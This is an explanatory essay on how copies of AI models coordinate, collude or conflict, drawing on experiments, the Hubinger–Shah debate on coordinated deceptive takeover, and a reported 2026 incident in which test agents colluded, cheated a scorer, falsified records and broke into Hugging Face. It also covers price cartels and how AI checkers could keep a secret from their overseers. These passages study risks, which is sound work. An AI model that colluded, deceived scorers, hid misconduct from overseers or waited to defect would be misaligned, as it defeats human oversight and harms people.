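Anthropic suspects that the difference is partly due to whether a model considers the other agents' goals. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating.

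The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access and agreed to a truce. A server lockout is easy to reverse, but the military equivalent might be a first strike. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can use force sooner.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They compared how well the three versions of the software performed, and the losers handed over the server. This resembles the lotteries Fearon discussed for prizes that can't be divided. The method wasn't entirely impartial, because the agent writing in Rust looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions to honour a deal the agents had made among themselves. That was sensible in a dispute over a server, but a government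 would be unlikely to accept it from an AI negotiating over a province. Rival governments also have no common superior whom their agents could ask to decide.

Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether three different models of similar ability would have made peace less often. The episodes were also short, and little was at stake. Still, the comparison between Claude models is good evidence that how a model treats other agents can matter far more than whether those agents are copies of it.

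### Copies that make the same choice

Copies in the same situation often choose the same thing without trying to. In an early version of another experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created branches (separate lines of work on the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When the researchers asked another group to build something impressive, more than half made one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

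Matching choices can do harm when agents compete for something scarce. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000. An agent that sends requests more often than the rest gets ahead, but the queue jams when they all do it. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

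Anthropic reported a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which copies of an AI agent could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the others to match its choice. These agents did make matching choices, but they chose to defect. Each may have planned to defect first without considering that the others might have the same plan. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

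Matching can also develop gradually, as each agent sees what the others do. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing, but most of the ten models tested tended to pick the more popular option. A small majority could therefore grow until every agent agreed.

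Some models followed the majority more strongly than others, and this limited how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. This helps with problems like choosing a side of the road, where any shared choice will do. But no agent in the experiment preferred one option to the other, and neither option was wrong. De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a harmful state purely through conformity.

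Agents running on different models can also influence one another in predictable ways. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports on a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A simple rule for how agents change their answers in response to others predicted their next answers with about 80% accuracy, and it did better than the alternatives for both models.

Groups of copies seem to vary less than groups of people. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified agents by their behavior in a cooperation task and put 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all Llama agents in the same cooperative type. Human groups usually include some free-riders, though the human data came from a different game. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found less variety among simulated players than among people in a dilemma played on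 a network, but the models differed too much from one another to be interchangeable.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different histories and won't all be instances of Claude. It still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Copies with a shared goal

Hubinger's argument should hold most easily for copies with the same goal, and such copies do sometimes coordinate well. Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical request to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and a forum for discussing the work. The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Identical copies can therefore divide up work without assigned roles when they have time and a place to talk.

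The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But the separate agents had to search the core parts of the software, and roughly half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient when counting only flaws in the core parts. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would have found more than using either alone.

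In that task, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. To test agents that depend on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Every group had a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups also had assigned roles or a chief executive, which made little difference. All the games were bad, but the groups failed in different ways.

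Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often proposed changes that clashed with one another and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they avoided collaboration and each kept to its own files. That works only if somebody can split the task into nearly separate parts. Only the Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files.

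Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that partial instructions can make it harder for agents to divide work. Agents did well when their assignments were very clear, because they followed them, and when assignments were very vague, because they adapted. They did worst in between, when their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles.

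Copies also struggle to combine what they know. In another experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which person to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. For example, everyone might know that candidate A has ten years of experience and candidate B has two, but only one agent knows that A's last employer dismissed A for fraud. For the group to choose well, that agent has to realise that its fact is decisive, and the others have to trust it over the apparent consensus.

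Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The four copies in each group had the same weights, shared a goal and could talk freely, but they had different information, and most models were bad at pooling it.

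Huang and colleagues saw a similar pull towards the majority, which tended to win repeated group discussions even when the agent chairing them initially disagreed with it. A group of copies may be especially prone to this if each agent finds the others' reasoning familiar and convincing, but neither study compared copies with mixed groups.

Trusting other agents more isn't a complete solution, because some may lie. Anthropic also had a single agent choose routes and make similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the liar by looking for contradictions between reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, which is encouraging for agents that will have to check a rival's claims.

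### Copies that share a resource

In many dangerous coordination problems, the agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, because everyone benefits from restraint but each agent gains by taking more. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested language models in GovSim, a simulation in which groups of agents live off a renewable resource, and most groups used it up.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, repeated the problem with newer models and measured when the damage begins. Four copies of one model each ran a household that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. They could draw on a shared reserve, and each had instructions to keep its own supply going. They couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken. If the reserve holds *S* kilowatt-hours (kWh) and can hold at most *K*, it regains

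*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

each day, where *r* is the rate of renewal. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. In the hardest condition, *K* was 60 at the start and *r* was 0.611, so the reserve regained 9.17 kWh a day at 30 kWh but only about 5.1 kWh at 10 kWh. Once the agents had drawn it down too far, it recovered more slowly and the problem got worse.

Together, the households needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The copies kept the reserve healthy when renewal could cover that amount, but all three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3) drained it when renewal fell short. In the hardest condition, the reserve was practically empty within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs.

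The agents could have avoided this with fairly small cuts in electricity use. At the start, renewal fell short by 1.83 kWh a day, or less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, and each household could switch off some of its 10 kWh of nightly demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish households would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round 95% as much as the one before, but at 90% they would have drained it about as badly as the agents did. The experiment doesn't show whether the cause was poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews, or a failure to coordinate.

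Similarity could in principle have helped the agents conserve the reserve. An agent that expected three copies of itself to take as much as it did would have counted each kilowatt-hour it took as four, and so would have had much more reason to hold back. But the agents saw only their own circumstances and the state of the reserve, so they had little reason to think this way.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more if someone tells them that they are playing against themselves. In their two-player game, each player gets 10 points a round for 20 rounds and can put any number of them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. A player who contributes *C* points when the total is *T* earns

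(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

A player gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish player that considers only what its own choice causes will contribute nothing. But if a copy is certain to match its contribution, the player gets back 1.6 points for each point it contributes, so an evidential reasoner will contribute all 10.

Researchers had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3, but falsely told some of them that the opponent was the same model. When both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, this claim raised all four models' contributions by an average of 2.0 to 3.3 points a round. When both had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, it lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Evidential reasoning can explain the increase but not the decrease. The increase largely disappeared in a second study with reworded instructions,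 no reminders of the opponent's name and no request for reasoning. In that study, the claim changed selfish players' contributions by between −0.6 and +0.5 points.

A third study put four copies of the same model in each group and told only some groups that they were playing with copies. This isolates the effect of what the agents are told, because their actual similarity stays the same. When they knew they faced copies, Sonnet 4 agents told to seek mutual benefit contributed up to 2.5 points more in a round, and so did Qwen3 agents told to be selfish. Llama 4 agents told to be selfish contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing that they faced copies therefore affected some of these models, but not in a consistent direction. The models date from 2025 or earlier and played for points, so newer ones might respond differently.

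More reasoning doesn't reliably help in these games either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often became free-riders in a public goods game, while models that answered directly mostly cooperated. In the energy study, more reasoning brought Gemini's reserve from an average of 46% below the level of fastest renewal to 10% below it, but GPT and Grok did no better.

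Agents that can watch each other cooperate more easily. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same wholesale price, and told them to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Each seller could see at once if another undercut it and respond, whereas the households in the energy study had no such information. This could explain why the sellers held back and the households didn't, although the two experiments also used different models and rules.

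Huang and colleagues also saw sellers drift into high prices without a way to communicate, and warnings against collusion often failed to stop them. This was successful coordination for the sellers, and the same ability would have saved the energy reserve.

### Groups of copies and mixed groups

Several 2026 studies ran the same task with copies of one model and with mixed groups. The clearest result in favour of copies comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026). Teams of three agents explored, built and fought in a simulated world. Some tasks needed two or three agents to act at once, and others needed one agent to finish what another had started. The researchers scored these joint tasks separately from ordinary ones, as a percentage of the maximum reward.

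The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5% on joint tasks at the hardest setting. GPT-5.4 was second best at ordinary tasks but scored only 4.2% on joint ones, so a model that plays a game well alone doesn't necessarily play it well with copies of itself. Removing communication lowered scores the most, from 17.5% to 5.3% for Gemini and from 8.8% to 3.8% for Gemma 4 31B. Reducing reasoning also lowered both models' scores, which it didn't do in the games where agents could profit from free-riding.

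Tessera and colleagues then formed six mixed teams and compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each had worked alongside copies of itself. Every mixed team did worse on joint tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although most did slightly better on ordinary tasks.

Part of that gap could arise even if similarity has no effect. Suppose a task succeeds only if two agents each do their part, which model X does 90% of the time and model Y 30%. Two Xs succeed 81% of the time and two Ys 9%, for an average of 45%. An X and a Y together succeed only 27% of the time, because the task fails whenever Y does, even if X does its part.

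This can't explain why a mixed team did worse than copies of its weakest member. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0%, although each of the three had scored at least 8.8% when teamed with its own copies. When the researchers changed which model had which role, the same team scored 8.6%. The exact figures are uncertain because each team had only ten runs, but they suggest that copies share habits of planning or communication that help them act together.

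In dilemmas, the benefit of using copies of one model depends much more on which model it is. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in two worlds, one where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river and another where trees stop producing if the agents strip them. The agents had to discover many of the rules and couldn't communicate. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds. They shared the cleaning more widely than copies of other models did and left apples on the trees for longer.

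Even so, the Claude copies became less restrained with experience. They played five trials in each world, and from the third trial on, nearly all of them wrote in their notes that saving apples was pointless because the others would take them. They then took the apples themselves. This closely resembles Hofstadter's "reverberant doubt", where similar players talk themselves out of cooperating because each suspects that the others are wavering.

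Guo and colleagues also ran both worlds with one Claude and four agents from other model families. In the river world, Claude kept cleaning even after it noticed that some of the others had almost stopped. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the agents that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed group still collected more apples than any group of copies except Claude's. In the tree world, Claude gave up its restraint, and the mixed group stripped the trees as quickly as copies of the other models did. Replacing four Claudes with other models made the agents both less similar and less restrained, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The experiment also used only three versions of each world.

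*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that copies of an AI system may appear to cooperate when they are only following a fixed habit. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Each player keeps 20 if everyone pays a fair share of 20, and can expect to keep 40(1 − *p*) if nobody pays. The group should therefore pay only if *p* is at least one half.

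The researchers tested groups of copies at 11 risk levels, from no risk to certain catastrophe. The best possible payoff averaged 25.5 units per player across those levels.

| Model | Average payment when there was no risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
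| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk of catastrophe, and most contributed about the same amount at every level of risk. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%. Gemini's copies would have contributed the same 20 units at zero risk, so their apparently perfect cooperation at high risk doesn't show that they were responding to the danger. When the instructions said that only a player's own payoff mattered, most of the models contributed much less at zero risk, which suggests that this behavior depends on how the task is described.

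Such habits can work well among copies of one model and badly in mixed groups. Qwen3 usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five Gemini players and one Qwen3 player all kept to their habits, they would contribute 5 × 20 + 18 = 118 units, two short of the target. Such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, while groups made up only of Gemini copies never failed. But mixing models could also help a group succeed. Six copies of Qwen3 almost never reached the target, whereas five Qwen3 players and one Grok player that contributed more than an equal share usually did.

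In any single game, whoever contributes least ends up with the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues also modelled a population in which agents copy others that earn more, which bears on what happens when people choose their agents by performance. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen3 tended to take over, and at a risk of 90%, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if every model had been equally common. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini tended to take over instead at moderate and high risk. Competition among a handful of powerful actors could therefore favour agents that let the group fail, even where competition in a larger population would favour agents that contribute their share.

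## When easy coordination between AI systems is the danger

The AI sellers that colluded on prices coordinated very well, at their buyers' expense. AI systems that find it easy to avoid war with one another may find it just as easy to act together against people. Hubinger drew this conclusion himself, and expected that if the first advanced AI systems were deceptive, people would probably get no warning before all of them turned on humanity.

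### Waiting for the right moment

A deceptively aligned AI has goals its developers don't want, but behaves well because it expects them to correct it or shut it down otherwise. Suppose developers miss this in training and release several such systems with different goals. Each has a reason to try to seize control soon, because a rival might do so first or its developer might replace it with a system that has other goals. An AI that tries too early will probably fail, and its failure will warn people.

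Hubinger argued that similar systems would escape this pressure. If they share goals and can coordinate, they can wait for the best opportunity and then all defect at once, leaving people no chance to recover.

For example, suppose a deceptive AI has a 5% chance of seizing control this year, and whichever system holds its position next year will have an 80% chance. The AI thinks there is a 95% chance that its developer will replace it before then. If the replacement will have different goals, waiting gives the AI only a 4% chance of getting what it wants (0.05 × 0.8), so it does better to try now, though it will probably fail. If the replacement will share its goals, waiting raises that chance to 80%. This assumes that the AI cares about the result and not about who achieves it, since an AI that wanted power for itself would still have a reason to try now.

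Similarity also makes it less likely that one system will give the others away by mistake. A group of independent systems is more likely to include at least one that fails than a group of copies that always fail together. But if the copies wrongly conclude that it is time to act, they will all act at once, which could do much more damage than one system acting alone.

### Five possible warnings

Shah listed five ways that people might still get a warning. He and Hubinger disagreed about how similarity would affect them.

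| Possible warning | Effect of similarity, according to Shah | Effect of similarity, according to Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which shows what a more capable version would do | Almost none | Unsure |
| A misaligned AI tries to deceive people, and they catch it | Almost none | Less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle |
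| A misaligned AI is about to lose its place to a new system and tries a plan that it expects to fail | Almost none | Less likely, because the new system will probably share its goals |
| A person shows convincingly that an AI is misaligned | Almost none | None |
| Another AI shows convincingly that an AI is misaligned | Less likely | Less likely |

Shah and Hubinger disagreed partly about what counts as a warning. Shah included problems that researchers find during training, since these could convince experts that the danger is real. Hubinger counted only cases where a deployed AI causes obvious harm. He compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example. He agreed that similarity between AI systems would hardly affect the chance of finding deception before deployment.

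Shah also asked why a deceptive AI would be good at hiding its deception. Hubinger answered that developers would presumably catch an incompetent deceiver in training and not deploy it. The deceptive systems that were deployed would then be the ones good enough to pass the tests, which leaves the question of whether people would catch any of them later.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

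Shah thought Hubinger's argument depended on a sudden jump in what AI systems can do as a group, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. If their abilities grew gradually, people should see clumsy attempts first.

Another reader replied that no jump is necessary. If an AI learns to deceive people and to judge its chances of taking over the world before it is able to do it, it won't try until it is likely to succeed, even if all three abilities improve smoothly. The reader compared this to a mutiny, where the crew's morale may fall a little every week but the captain gets no warning because the mutineers keep quiet until enough sailors have joined them.

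Shah accepted that the first attempt at a takeover might succeed, but he expected AI systems to deceive people for smaller prizes long before that. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money, for example. People routinely deceive one another for much less than control of the world. The other reader thought that an AI would usually hold back from such deception too, because its owners would want the money back and would shut it down.

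Shah eventually put numbers on his expectations. He assumed that there would be no sudden jump and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of such harm were doing a significant amount of work. He gave these chances of a warning:

- 95% for minor harm that mostly damages trust, such as a cleaning robot that knowingly sweeps dust under the rug
- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement
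- 60% for major damage, such as secretly blowing up an enemy's building
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world

The mutiny example is convincing about takeovers, but less so about smaller deceptions. An AI would have to value its long-term chances very highly to pass up every smaller gain, and many systems would have to do the same. However, smaller deceptions might not help much as warnings. Shah expected them to make people much more careful, but the other reader expected only a moderate effect.

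### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them but could redact confidential details.

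OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity exam and meant each to work alone. Some found an unapproved way to leave messages for one another. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the agents that used this message board were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

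The agents wanted to pass the exam by cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The incident is therefore a large, unplanned test of how copies of a model behave when they discover one another.

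### What the copies did for one another

Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents were cooperating. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. They divided up the work, accepted assignments from a few coordinators, and agreed on ways to veto one another's plans.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. Hubinger had predicted that copies would cooperate quite effectively even if each had goals that referred to itself, and the incident supports his prediction. But the sacrifice was often smaller than it seems, because many of these agents believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing.

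OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. This explanation doesn't depend on identical weights. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents cooperated too, although they weren't copies of the research model. An equally large group of models from different developers might have behaved the same way, but nobody has run that comparison.

The agents also often got in one another's way. Some ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before it went ahead. OpenAI concluded that the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", whereas David Krueger, in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, compared such a group to a bee colony and suggested that it may be better to think of it as a single mind.

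Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and left. One refused to let another email a stranger for access to data, and the agent it refused obeyed. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

But none of the agents told a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that even considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. This is worrying for anyone who hopes one AI will expose another, which Shah and Hubinger agreed is less likely when the systems are similar. The result is weaker evidence about agents that have a simple way to report misconduct and are told to use it.

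### What it says about lasting goals

Hubinger's scenario requires AI systems that share a goal over a long period and wait for a chance to achieve it. The agents in July were trying to pass an exam and acted as soon as they could. Nothing in the investigation shows that they would have kept working together once the exam no longer mattered.

The agents tried to fool the automated scorer by falsifying records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

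The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for the public to measure what the models could do. In a later test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the model's tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

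Their findings about motives also depend partly on AI analysis. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had.

### A warning that people nearly missed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It seems to support Shah's view more than Hubinger's, since the agents made a clumsy, visible attempt at something well short of a takeover, and people caught them. But the incident doesn't quite match the scenario Hubinger had in mind, because the agents were in a test and were mainly trying to deceive a scorer.

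Smaller warnings had appeared for weeks. An agent left the first such message on May 12, and by late May a team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI uncovered the agents' activity only after a security alert on July 19, days after the break-in. It then delayed some of its most advanced training and moved staff to safety work. OpenAI did little in response to the smaller warnings and much more after the break-in, which fits the view of the reader who disagreed with Shah.

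Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggests there may not be another warning as clear. She thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. She also expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. A group of such agents might recruit newer models and try to give them its goals, until it controlled how the company developed AI.

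That would be very close to what Hubinger described, including the transfer of goals from one generation to the next. But the scenario is one investigator's forecast, and it depends on agents having goals that outlast a single task. The incident is much better evidence that agents can organise themselves than that they will have such goals.

### Going wrong together without a plan

Many AI systems could turn on people at the same time even if none of them had been waiting to do so. In an analysis of the incident, the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes agents that scheme together from agents that go wrong together because they share a situation. Schemers carry a hidden goal from one task to the next and watch for the right moment to act on it. The other agents may behave well in most situations, but something in their current one makes them misbehave. If the agents are copies, whatever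 makes one misbehave is likely to affect many of them in the same way.

This could happen in two ways. A harmful idea can spread from agent to agent through messages, as when agents in July justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it. Or many agents can encounter the same trigger independently. Suppose 5,000 instances of a model maintain an AI company's software and all read the same page of instructions. If something on that page makes the model misbehave, all 5,000 may do so on the same morning without communicating.

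It isn't clear how much the messages changed the agents in July. Most agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may mainly have encouraged what they were already trying to do. The foundation also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit.

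The foundation considers this kind of failure less dangerous than coordinated scheming, because agents that don't choose when to defect are more likely to do so while people can still stop them. But it thinks AI companies underestimate the danger. A company might show that its model has no lasting hidden goals and conclude that a mass defection is impossible, although a shared trigger could still cause one. The foundation therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

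It also suggests that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent can often achieve a modest goal alone, but one with a very ambitious goal needs help, so it has more reason to recruit others. The evidence from July is mixed. The agents did look for help when stuck, but the group never pursued anything more ambitious than beating the exam.

### When a remedy causes the opposite problem

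Developers can train agents to cooperate less, but that may bring back the conflicts that similarity between the agents was supposed to prevent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, each way of training agents together creates a different danger.

Agents trained in teams may learn to defer to other agents, which makes it easier for a group to draw them into something harmful. If they also have to keep their messages short, they may develop a shorthand that people can't read. A developer could instead reward each agent for its own contribution to the team, but the agents might then exaggerate what they had done, or hide it so that others couldn't take the credit.

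Competition between AI systems also carries risks. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten its rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and some business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.

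OpenAI now plans to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which should make it harder for a group to recruit them. But the foundation warns that an agent trained to resist outside influence may hold on to its current goal too firmly and become harder for people to correct. Two such agents with conflicting orders might also be slower to reach a truce like the one the copies of Mythos 5 reached when they had to share a server.

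Adding an AI that penalises bad behaviour may not solve the problem either. If cheating or collusion still earns a high reward, agents are under pressure to hide it, and they might even collude with the AI grading them.

### Checkers that won't protect each other

Some researchers would rather make it hard for AI systems to collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that people could safely get help from superintelligent systems they don't trust, because collusion is easy to prevent among systems that only answer questions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument in game-theoretic terms, as a search for conditions in which even a completely selfish AI would lose by colluding.

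The prisoner's dilemma shows what such conditions might look like. Suppose two AI systems check the same plan and both know it contains a hidden danger. Keeping quiet counts as cooperating with the other system and exposing the danger counts as defecting, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In this case people want both systems to defect, and they will if they are selfish and consider only what their own choices cause.

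Copies are a worse choice for this job. If they reason evidentially, each will keep quiet as long as it is more than 71% sure that the other will make the same choice. Raising the reward for being the only one to speak up from 5 to 20 increases that threshold to 91%, and a reward of 100 increases it to 98%. Rewards can therefore break up collusion between systems that are only fairly similar, but no reward is large enough if each copy is certain that the other will make the same choice. Everything that would help copies cooperate in a dispute between states, such as the ability to inspect each other, would also help them keep a secret from their overseers.

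Even very different systems might collude if they are capable enough. One commentator found Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but not for two unconstrained systems, such as a pair debating before a human judge. For such pairs, the commentator sided with Eliezer Yudkowsky and expected collusion to become almost certain as the systems approached superintelligence.

The Hugging Face incident shows that keeping agents in separate test environments isn't enough to stop them from colluding. It doesn't refute Drexler, because the agents had little reason to expose one another when nobody had offered them a reward for it.

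### Dividing power among many systems

In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a broader case for having many AI systems. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will share those values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is safer because people could survive as part of a coalition, as small states do.

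The argument works only if the systems are different enough for some to be aligned when others aren't. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of 20 unrelated systems is aligned is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. With 20 copies of one system, the chance is still 10%, because they are all aligned or all misaligned. If Hubinger is right about homogeneity, dividing power among many systems gives people almost none of this protection.

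Diversity may not help if humanity needs several allies. If it needs at least five of the 20 systems on its side, the chance of getting them is only about 4% with unrelated systems, compared with 10% with copies. So the case for diversity depends on how much a few aligned systems could do against a misaligned majority.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether power would stay divided at all. In the model, the first powerful AI attacks any potential rival as soon as it can. The second AI survives only if

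attack time > lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival that is 15 days behind will be ready in time, while one that is 60 days behind won't.

Selling copies of the leading system to everyone would shorten the lag and is the easiest way to help keep power divided. But it would also make the systems more alike, which might remove the variety that was supposed to make divided power safe. The model assumes the systems can't avoid a fight by bargaining, which may be too pessimistic for copies with the same goals.

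Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems. If such wars were likely enough, they say, gambling on a single AI might be safer, but they still tentatively favour dividing power among several.

Diversity could add to that danger, since different systems may find it harder to verify each other's promises or agree on what is fair. Whether diversity is worth the risk depends largely on how good people are at alignment. Suppose that one aligned system is enough to protect humanity. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, 20 unrelated systems are safer than 20 copies of one system unless their differences add at least an 89% risk or so of ruinous war. If each has a 90% chance, the copies are safer when that added risk is above about 10%.
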